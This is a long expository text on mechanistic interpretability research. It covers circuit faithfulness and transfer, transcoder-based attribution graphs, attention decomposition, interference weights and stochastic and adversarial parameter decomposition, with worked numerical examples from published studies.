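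The result of a test also depends on what researchers count as outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B, but not the edge from A to C. Many researchers keep all of A's output when they test the circuit, so A can still influence C. In Pythia-1.4b, testing the shared core this way gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the chosen edges. Wang and colleagues' 87 per cent comes from the more permissive test, since they kept or removed whole heads at each position.

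### One circuit or several?

An average over a dataset can also hide that a model handles different prompts in different ways. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset in which half the prompts were additions and half asked which object was in a certain box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Llama-3.1-8B and scored faithfulness on a scale where a fully ablated model gets 0 and the full model gets 1, though scores can fall outside this range.

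| Circuit from | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is mostly two circuits joined together. Of its edges, 98 per cent also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits, but only 28 per cent appear in both of them. This can't be seen from its faithfulness score, so the mixed circuit looks like an excellent explanation of both tasks.

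To test whether the same thing happens within a single task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
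|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copying a sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. However, 101 of the pairs came from the box task, so the totals mostly reflect that task. A failed transfer only means that the loss was larger than the noise, so some of these circuits may still work fairly well on the other variant.

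Rai and colleagues conclude that models often use several mechanisms for one task. They propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for every group. This method separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

Bayat Makou and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion, that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence of words, varying only how common the words were in the training data. In Pythia-1.4b, pairs of circuits for equally common words shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined edges, compared with 36.6 per cent for words of different frequency. So most of the difference appeared even when they repeated the search on the same kind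 of data.

The remaining difference had little effect on what the circuits did. In Pythia-1.4b, edges found for only one word-frequency group helped the other groups 97 per cent as much as their own, so there was little sign that they did something special for that group. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. The researchers also built small transformers that used two mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

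These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both papers treat transfer as better evidence than overlap, and both find that circuits transfer well on the task they have in common, copying a sequence. Changing how common the words are also alters the input much less than rewriting the sentence does. A model could plausibly have one mechanism for copying and several for finding an object in a box.

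The two teams disagree more about transfers that work in only one direction, which make up 86 of Rai and colleagues' 136 pairs. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two partly overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4b, where circuits for rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rarer ones. But they attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words had more edges.

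Rai and colleagues gave every circuit the same share of the model's edges, so size can't fully explain their results. But a harder variant may need more of the same mechanism, so a fixed number of edges could be enough for one variant and too few for another. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Four of them involve the indirect-object task, so the circuit that Wang and colleagues found with 15 sentence templates may not be the one GPT-2 small uses for every sentence of that kind.

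## Circuits made of features

Circuits made of attention heads or neurons are hard to understand because each head or neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. Superposition also spreads each feature over many neurons, so these circuits need many nodes. If dictionary latents match features better than neurons do, circuits with latents as nodes should be smaller and easier to understand.

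In 2024, Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE latents and called them sparse feature circuits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that about 100 latents explained most of what the small language model Pythia-70M does on subject–verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller, and their faithfulness was only 0.21, compared with 1 for the full model.

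SAE latents also have a drawback as nodes. They describe the activations at one point, so thousands of nonlinear neurons lie between a latent before an MLP and a latent after it. No single number describes how strongly the first affects the second, because the effect depends on what else is active. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 1, but has no effect when x₂ is 0.

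### Transcoders

A transcoder gets round this problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output y from the MLP's input, instead of reconstructing the input. With ŷ as the decoder's prediction, training minimises:

loss = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² + a sparsity penalty on the latents

Each latent reads from the stream along one direction, e, and writes to it along another, d. The weight of the direct connection from latent s to a latent t in a later layer is therefore the dot product of d for s with e for t. If this weight is 0.5 and s has an activation of 4, s adds 2 to t's input. The weight is the same on every prompt, which *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents as the main advantage of transcoders.

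Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With x_ℓ as the stream at layer ℓ and a_ℓ as the latents' activations there:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Wℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

loss = Σ over layers of ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ over latents of tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

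Here dᵢ is the concatenation of all the vectors that latent i writes. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active latents.

Latents in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) write to several layers to avoid repetition. Models often amplify the same feature over successive layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step chain of latents, all about Copenhagen. The CLT replaced this chain with latents in layer 1.

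### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction. The result is the replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, fix the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at the values they had in the original model. Add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer and position, as an "error node".
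3. Draw a node for each token embedding, active latent, error and likely output token, and calculate the edges between them.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Group latents that play similar roles.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the replacement model from step 1 on an 18-layer research model, using a CLT with 10 million latents. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded easy cases. Errors build up across layers because each layer's latents read a stream that earlier errors have already altered.

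After step 2, the match is exact. This isn't evidence for the transcoder, though, because the error nodes would make even a useless transcoder match. What step 2 achieves is linearity. With attention and normalisation fixed, the edge from latent s to latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, either straight along the stream or through the fixed attention heads. The edges into t add up to its input before the threshold. If a latent for Texas has an input of 4, for example, the graph might attribute 3 to latents for Dallas, 0.6 to latents for "state" and 0.4 to an error node. Error nodes have no inputs of their own, so the trail stops there.

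Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values and scale them so that the inputs to each node add up to one. If N is the resulting matrix, N² gives the strength of all two-step paths, N³ of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

Researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then prune the edges between them. This typically leaves one in 10 nodes and one in 500 edges.

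The researchers do the grouping in step 5 by hand. Three latents in one graph responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the prompt, which involved an acronym. Grouping is also necessary because the latents are often too specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, completed twelve prompts with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve.

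Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from latents and tokens instead of errors, weighted by the nodes' influence. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. In one sample graph, the CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39 per cent of the influence began at error nodes. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

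The gap comes from the length of the paths. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, 64 per cent of the influence traces back to the prompt after two steps, but only 41 per cent after four. CLTs do better largely because their paths are shorter. Scores haven't risen much since. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four rules for choosing which latents in a CLT are active, and the best rule scored about 0.62 for replacement and 0.90 for completeness.

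A graph can fail completely on a particular prompt even when the average is good. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so it couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a CLT with 30 million latents. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

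The graph contained both routes. In one, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activated a group that makes the model name a capital. Together, these two groups activated latents that raise the score of "Austin". The other route was a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that did not pass through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model by inhibiting one group at a time, setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

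They then tried to change the intermediate step. They first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The graph matched the original but had latents for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". They then inhibited the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model again answered "Sacramento".

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce this answer. The model must have some mechanism that uses a state and a request for a capital to find the right city. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, although these sometimes needed a stronger intervention. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut.

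Some of the inhibition results are weaker evidence than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed and set the MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer. Within that range, one latent's direct effect on another has to agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They labelled and grouped the latents before running the interventions, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

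The need for negative multiples suggests that the groups are incomplete. If the Texas latents held everything the model uses to represent Texas here, setting them to zero should be enough. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their examples are cases where the method worked. Their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why an attention head moved it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows only that latents for "Sally" on the earlier token raised the score of "Sally" at the end. It doesn't show why the heads attended to that earlier token, which the account of induction heads explains.

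Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the attention scores. A head's score is a product of the stream at two positions. If the stream at each position is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs of latents:

score(i, j) = Σ over s at i, t at j of aₛaₜ(vₛᵀ W_QK vₜ) + terms for biases and errors

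Here vₛ and vₜ are the directions of the latents. A pair with activations of 2 and 3 and a connection of 0.5 adds 3 to the score. If nothing else changes, this multiplies the attention on position j relative to any other position by about 20.

The researchers also needed to know which heads carry each edge. Information can pass between two distant transcoder latents through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge could pass through more than one head in a row. But edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and that linearity was the reason for using transcoders.

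In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that attend to "Sally" respond both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents from the keys of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

The method also revealed a mechanism the model uses to answer yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set does so when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had guessed that the model would work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

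This still doesn't fully explain where a head attends, because the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the other positions' scores too. A position can receive the most attention because something lowered the other scores, and researchers have to look for such cases by hand.

Another approach is to make attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that it attends to fewer tokens. After this training, explaining 90 per cent of attention's contribution to an edge between CLT latents took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, this explains the retrained model, which may not work the way the original did.

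### Why a model got easy questions wrong

In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used attention between latents to explain a drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers began each prompt with a statement that the user intended harm. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and a model that recognised the right answer and always chose the other one would score close to zero, so the drop alone looks more like confusion than a consistent strategy of giving wrong answers.

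The researchers first checked whether the model still distinguished the correct option from the incorrect one. In 93 per cent of cases, "correct answer" latents were still more active on the correct option. But certain heads, which normally attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward, now often attended more to the wrong one. This ruled out the idea that the heads carried forward the correct letter and a later MLP reversed the result.

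The cause seemed to be a latent that is active when the model refuses a harmful request and offers an alternative. This refusal latent, in the heads' queries, interacts with latents in the keys that detect harmful phrases, and this lowers attention. The strength of the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of latents. The refusal latent hardly interacted with the "correct answer" latents, so it interferes with the choice indirectly.

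Inhibiting this one latent brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Inhibiting it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the latent acts through attention.

The explanation has gaps. Activating harm latents on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but inhibiting them on the correct option didn't consistently help, as it should have if they were driving attention away from that option. The refusal latent also interacts with parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and Goel and colleagues haven't worked out what these parts contribute. The base model, which hasn't yet been trained to be an assistant, got every question right even with the harmful statements, so later training must have either created the mechanism or extended it to these questions.

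### Steps that a transcoder can skip

A transcoder could reproduce every MLP output and still compute it differently from the MLP. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original network calculates the absolute value of each number in its input separately, using two ReLU neurons for each. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned the same method. But when one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder memorised it with a dedicated latent, although the original network does not treat that input as a special case. It did this because handling the input with one latent is sparser than using three.

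Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. When they ablated latents on 20 prompts, the effect on other latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. By this measure, per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs.

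In February 2026, the LessWrong post *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also an ICML 2026 paper, argued that CLTs have their own bias, toward circuits that don't match the network's computation. Its test case was a network with two MLPs, built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first MLP computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. Per-layer transcoders learned these two steps. A CLT reproduced all the outputs perfectly but had no active latents in the second layer. Instead, it learned eight latents in the first layer that work as a lookup table and write the final answer directly, including one for each of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true.

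The training objective favors this shortcut. Once a latent is active, writing to more layers adds little to the sparsity penalty. If it writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, the joined vector dᵢ has length √4 = 2. Four separate latents, each writing a vector of length one in its own layer, have lengths that add up to 4. The tanh further weakens the penalty for latents that are already strongly active. So whenever early latents can reproduce a later step, the CLT can lower its sparsity penalty by leaving that step out.

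The researchers found signs of this in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the output came from CLT latents in the first two layers.

The two methods gave different accounts of how the model made one prediction. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" in the licence's list of verbs. The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these latents changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model can't have memorised. The CLT had no matching latents, and its graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

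One commenter on the post wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, because they only cared about unfaithfulness that leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Another pointed out that one layer can compute the toy function, and thought the licence example might just be a CLT missing one feature. The researchers replied that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and that this network used two steps.

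In the toy model, the CLT's circuit gives a wrong prediction about an intervention rather than a new input. It implies that cutting the connection between the two MLPs shouldn't matter, but doing so breaks the original network. The language model evidence is less certain because, as the researchers acknowledge, nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, and the per-layer transcoders could be the ones adding structure that the model doesn't have.

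The researchers' preferred remedy was to penalise each layer's vector separately, so that four vectors of length one would incur a total penalty of 4. They hadn't tested it. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active latents were spread across layers.

If the argument is right, CLTs tend to merge steps, so a CLT graph that shows a single step is poor evidence that the model took only one. The argument casts less doubt on the Dallas graph, because the Texas step appeared despite this tendency and the swap to California confirmed it.

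### Replications, and a case for neurons

Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, reports that several other organisations have replicated the basic method. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open library for finding these circuits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses this library with a public CLT of about 2.5 million latents to study the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B.

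The interpretability company Goodfire ran a harder check, using a task whose mechanism researchers already partly understood. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 59 per cent of the time. The researchers then traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found influential latents that activate just before larger numbers in ordinary text. One activated even when the later date was in Roman numerals.

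However, the latents differed from the neurons that the earlier study of this task had found. Several promoted much the same end years whatever the start year, so one could favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. This puzzled the researchers, but no single latent or neuron can compare years on its own, so different start years need different latents. One latent that fits this explanation well affected the output only for start years from 06 to 14, and favoured end years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire had selected latents using a single prompt, so it would have missed those that handle later start years.

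*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar steps for the Dallas question in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B. *ADAG* automates the grouping and labelling, and it groups neurons instead of latents. One group combines Dallas and Texas. If groups of neurons can reveal the same steps, the case for replacing neurons with latents is weaker.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, weakens it further. The paper tests whether each output of a transcoder responds to small changes in each input the same way the MLP's output does. In late layers, transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the MLP's own neurons. Latents that closely match individual neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' score, while the remaining latents scored only about 0.1 by themselves in most layers.

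Small changes are only one test, and Olah argues that a good transcoder shouldn't match the MLP's responses perfectly, because some of those responses are side effects of superposition. Ameisen and colleagues also compared transcoders with neurons, after setting weakly active neurons to zero to make the rest easier to interpret. Both kinds of transcoder combined interpretability and accuracy better than the neurons did, but the researchers still expected graphs made from raw neurons to yield many insights.

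## Superposition in the weights

An attribution graph explains a single prompt, but the virtual weights between latents are the same on every prompt, so in principle researchers could calculate them once and read them as a description of the whole model. But even if every latent matched a feature perfectly, many of the virtual weights would be meaningless, because the connections between features have to share the narrow residual stream just as the features do.

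### Why a narrow stream creates unwanted connections

The virtual weight from latent s to a later latent t is e_t · d_s, the dot product of t's reading direction with s's writing direction. If the columns of a matrix D are all the writing directions and the rows of a matrix E are all the reading directions, one product gives every virtual weight:

V = ED

If an attention head carries the information from one position to another, its output-value matrix goes between E and D, so V = E W_OV D.

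With 4,096 latents on each side, V has 16.8 million entries. But if the stream has 256 dimensions, E and D together contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each entry of V independently. Changing e_t to strengthen one connection also changes t's connections to most other latents.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrate the problem with the toy model of superposition. They treat it as a circuit that should copy each feature to its own output and do nothing else. In the pentagon, where five features share two dimensions, the virtual weights from feature 1 to the five outputs are:

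| Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.447 | 0.447 | −1.171 | −1.171 | 0.447 |

Only the weight to output 1 serves the circuit's purpose. The other features have the same pattern, so 20 of the 25 virtual weights are unwanted. If we set those 20 to zero and kept the bias of −0.447, the model would correctly read every combination of features that are fully on or off, including those the pentagon gets wrong. Olah and colleagues call such unwanted connections interference weights.

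Interference weights could be defined in two ways. The first definition treats interference as the difference between a model's actual weight and its ideal weight. The second counts any virtual weight as an interference weight if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Researchers wouldn't need to know the ideal weights to use the second definition, but they would have to test every pair of latents, and a large model has trillions of pairs.

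Real and interference weights overlap in size in a more realistic version of the toy model, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and each output depends on several inputs. The much easier approach of keeping large weights and ignoring small ones therefore doesn't work there. The two kinds of weights also seem to overlap for the base64 latent that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer language model.

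Training a second model from a different random seed can also help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In a simpler toy model with 100 features, the real weights were clearly positive for both seeds, while the interference weights for one seed were unrelated to those for the other. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) used a learned ranking of the virtual weights in the 128-feature model. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the complete model, so the ranking did separate out harmful weights.

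Whether researchers can ignore interference weights depends on what they want to know. These weights still affect the model's outputs, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues suspect that interference matters less for judging whether a model is aligned, but say they aren't fully convinced.

### Weighting connections by how often they are used

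In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights connect latents that are never active together, even across millions of tokens. A connection like this can be large without ever affecting anything. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used a score that takes this into account, now called expected residual attribution (ERA). Anthropic's circuit-tracing researchers later added a target-weighted version, TWERA. With a_s and a_t as the activations of the two latents, and E[…] as an average over all tokens, the scores are:

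ERA(s→t) = V_ts × E[a_s, counted only where a_t > 0]

TWERA(s→t) = V_ts × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Suppose s has a virtual weight of 3 to t and 0.5 to another latent, u. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, s and t are never active together, so both scores for the connection from s to t are zero. On 100 tokens, s has an activation of 4 and u has an activation of 2. On another 100, u has an activation of 1 and s is off. For the connection from s to u, the ERA is 0.5 × 400/1,000 = 0.2 and the TWERA is 0.5 × 800/300 = 1.33. TWERA is the average amount that s adds to u's input, with more weight on tokens where u is strongly active, so a connection to a rare latent can get a high TWERA.

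When the researchers sorted the connections of a latent for naming games by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. But a tiny virtual weight can score highly if its two latents are often active together, so the ranking may reflect which latents occur together more than how the model connects them. Both scores also miss inhibition. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, so the connection gets the same score as one that does nothing.

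### Every virtual weight in a one-layer model

The circuit-tracing researchers had assumed, but not tested, that the unused connections in Claude were interference. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test on a much smaller model. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights, a stream 256 numbers wide, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents, kept the transcoder's errors as a separate correction, and calculated every virtual weight. An input here is either a token from the vocabulary or one of the 1,024 positions in the text.

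| Virtual weights | Millions |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to latent, directly | 21.0 |
| Latent to logit | 16.8 |
| Input to logit, through a head | 83.9 |
| Input to latent, through a head | 83.9 |
| Pairs of inputs that determine attention | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of weights in the original model.

The model can complete the neurotransmitter name ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". However, the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is to the logit for "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Tokens and logits can be interpreted without a dictionary, so a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause of this connection.

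Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that goes directly to a token's logit, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² × E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. For example, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002 when its source is active at strength 1. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 500 times as much. A large weight can therefore be almost irrelevant if other parts of the model have already ruled out the token it favours.

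The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

A weight's size is sometimes a useful guide. The largest weights of a latent for Chinese text are helpful, and connect it to a Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But the largest weights of a latent for word endings in French and other European languages connect it to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, though some harmful weights remain near the top.

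A latent for newlines in code shows why inhibition matters. Attention sends it a similar signal on all kinds of whitespace, and negative direct weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on anything except newlines. These negative weights are its most effective direct weights. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions and, viewed alone, suggest that the latent detects where in the text a token is, but position information arriving through attention nearly cancels their contribution.

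To test whether these patterns held generally, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss, some moderately effective ones were helpful and others harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one.

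Removing the least effective weights costs little at first:

| Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 0.011 |
| 15% | 0.070 |

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An increase of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1 per cent less probability, on a geometric average. But 15 per cent of the virtual weights is still about 50 million. Keeping only 1 per cent, roughly the number of weights in the original model, badly damages the predictions.

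A better ranking probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Some of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but weights with clearly positive effects still make up tens of per cent of the sample, which implies tens of millions of helpful weights in the full model. Most help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43 per cent of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. However, they measured each weight separately, and removing millions at once could do more damage than the individual effects add up to.

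They conclude that removing interference isn't enough and that the model needs a better set of units. A language has a huge number of real patterns in which token follows which, so a table with a row for each token will be crowded even without superposition. If the model's computation is simpler when described in terms of languages or parts of speech, a few connections between those groups could replace thousands between tokens. The model was also still improving when training stopped, so some of its interference might have disappeared with more training.

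### Splitting up the weight matrices

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of latents. It tries to write a model's weights as a sum of components that each carry out a small part of the computation. The model should need only a few of these components on any given input.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method from early 2025, splits a model's weights into components that should add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that APD recovered the known mechanisms in toy models, including ones spread over several layers. But each component was as large as the whole model, which made APD impractical for larger models.

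Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) saves memory by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one matrices:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part UVᵀ takes the dot product of its input with V and multiplies U by the result. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Δ is whatever the parts leave out. A separate network estimates each part's causal importance on each input, from 0 if the part can be removed to 1 if all of it is necessary.

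In the original version of SPD, this estimate depended only on the part's input at one position. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". Identical inputs from the two occurrences of "bank" would have to get the same importance, although the second is probably more relevant to "manager". The paper therefore adapted SPD to sequences by making the estimate also depend on other positions.

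Goodfire first published a stronger method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the parts and the importance estimates together with five losses:

| Loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | The output survives the most damaging ablations of unimportant parts that a search can find |
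| Stochastic reconstruction | The output survives random ablations of unimportant parts |
| Importance minimality | Few parts are important on each input |
| Frequency minimality | Each part is important on few inputs |
| Size of Δ | The parts account for nearly all of the weights |

To calculate the reconstruction losses, the method multiplies each part by a number m between its importance g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays fully on, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the difference between the output probability distributions of the original and altered models, measured by KL divergence.

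Removing all the apparently unimportant parts at once is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel. Suppose part A adds 5 to a logit and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a method that tested only this case could wrongly label both as unimportant. Scaling A to 0.9 of its full strength and B to 0.2 changes the logit by 3.5, and removing only B changes it by 5. In a model with thousands of parts, random errors tend to cancel, so Bushnaq and colleagues also use gradient ascent to search for the combinations that cause the largest errors.

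The frequency loss discourages unrelated mechanisms from merging. Two parts that write along the same direction, UV₁ᵀ and UV₂ᵀ, add up to U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which is also a rank-one matrix. If each is fully important on a different 100 tokens, the importance loss counts 200 uses whether they merge or not. The frequency loss multiplies the number of uses, n, by log₂(1 + n), so it is lower for the two separate parts (about 1,332 in total) than for the merged one (about 1,530). Even so, the researchers saw signs that some parts in their decompositions still did two unrelated jobs.

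### VPD on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They decomposed the 28 million weights in its attention and MLP matrices, but not its embeddings. Of the 38,912 parts, 9,972 stayed in use, and on average 205 had some importance at each position. Each part contains either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so those 205 together contain less than 3 per cent as many numbers as the original matrices.

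Whether 205 parts are enough depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The last column of this table shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
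| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
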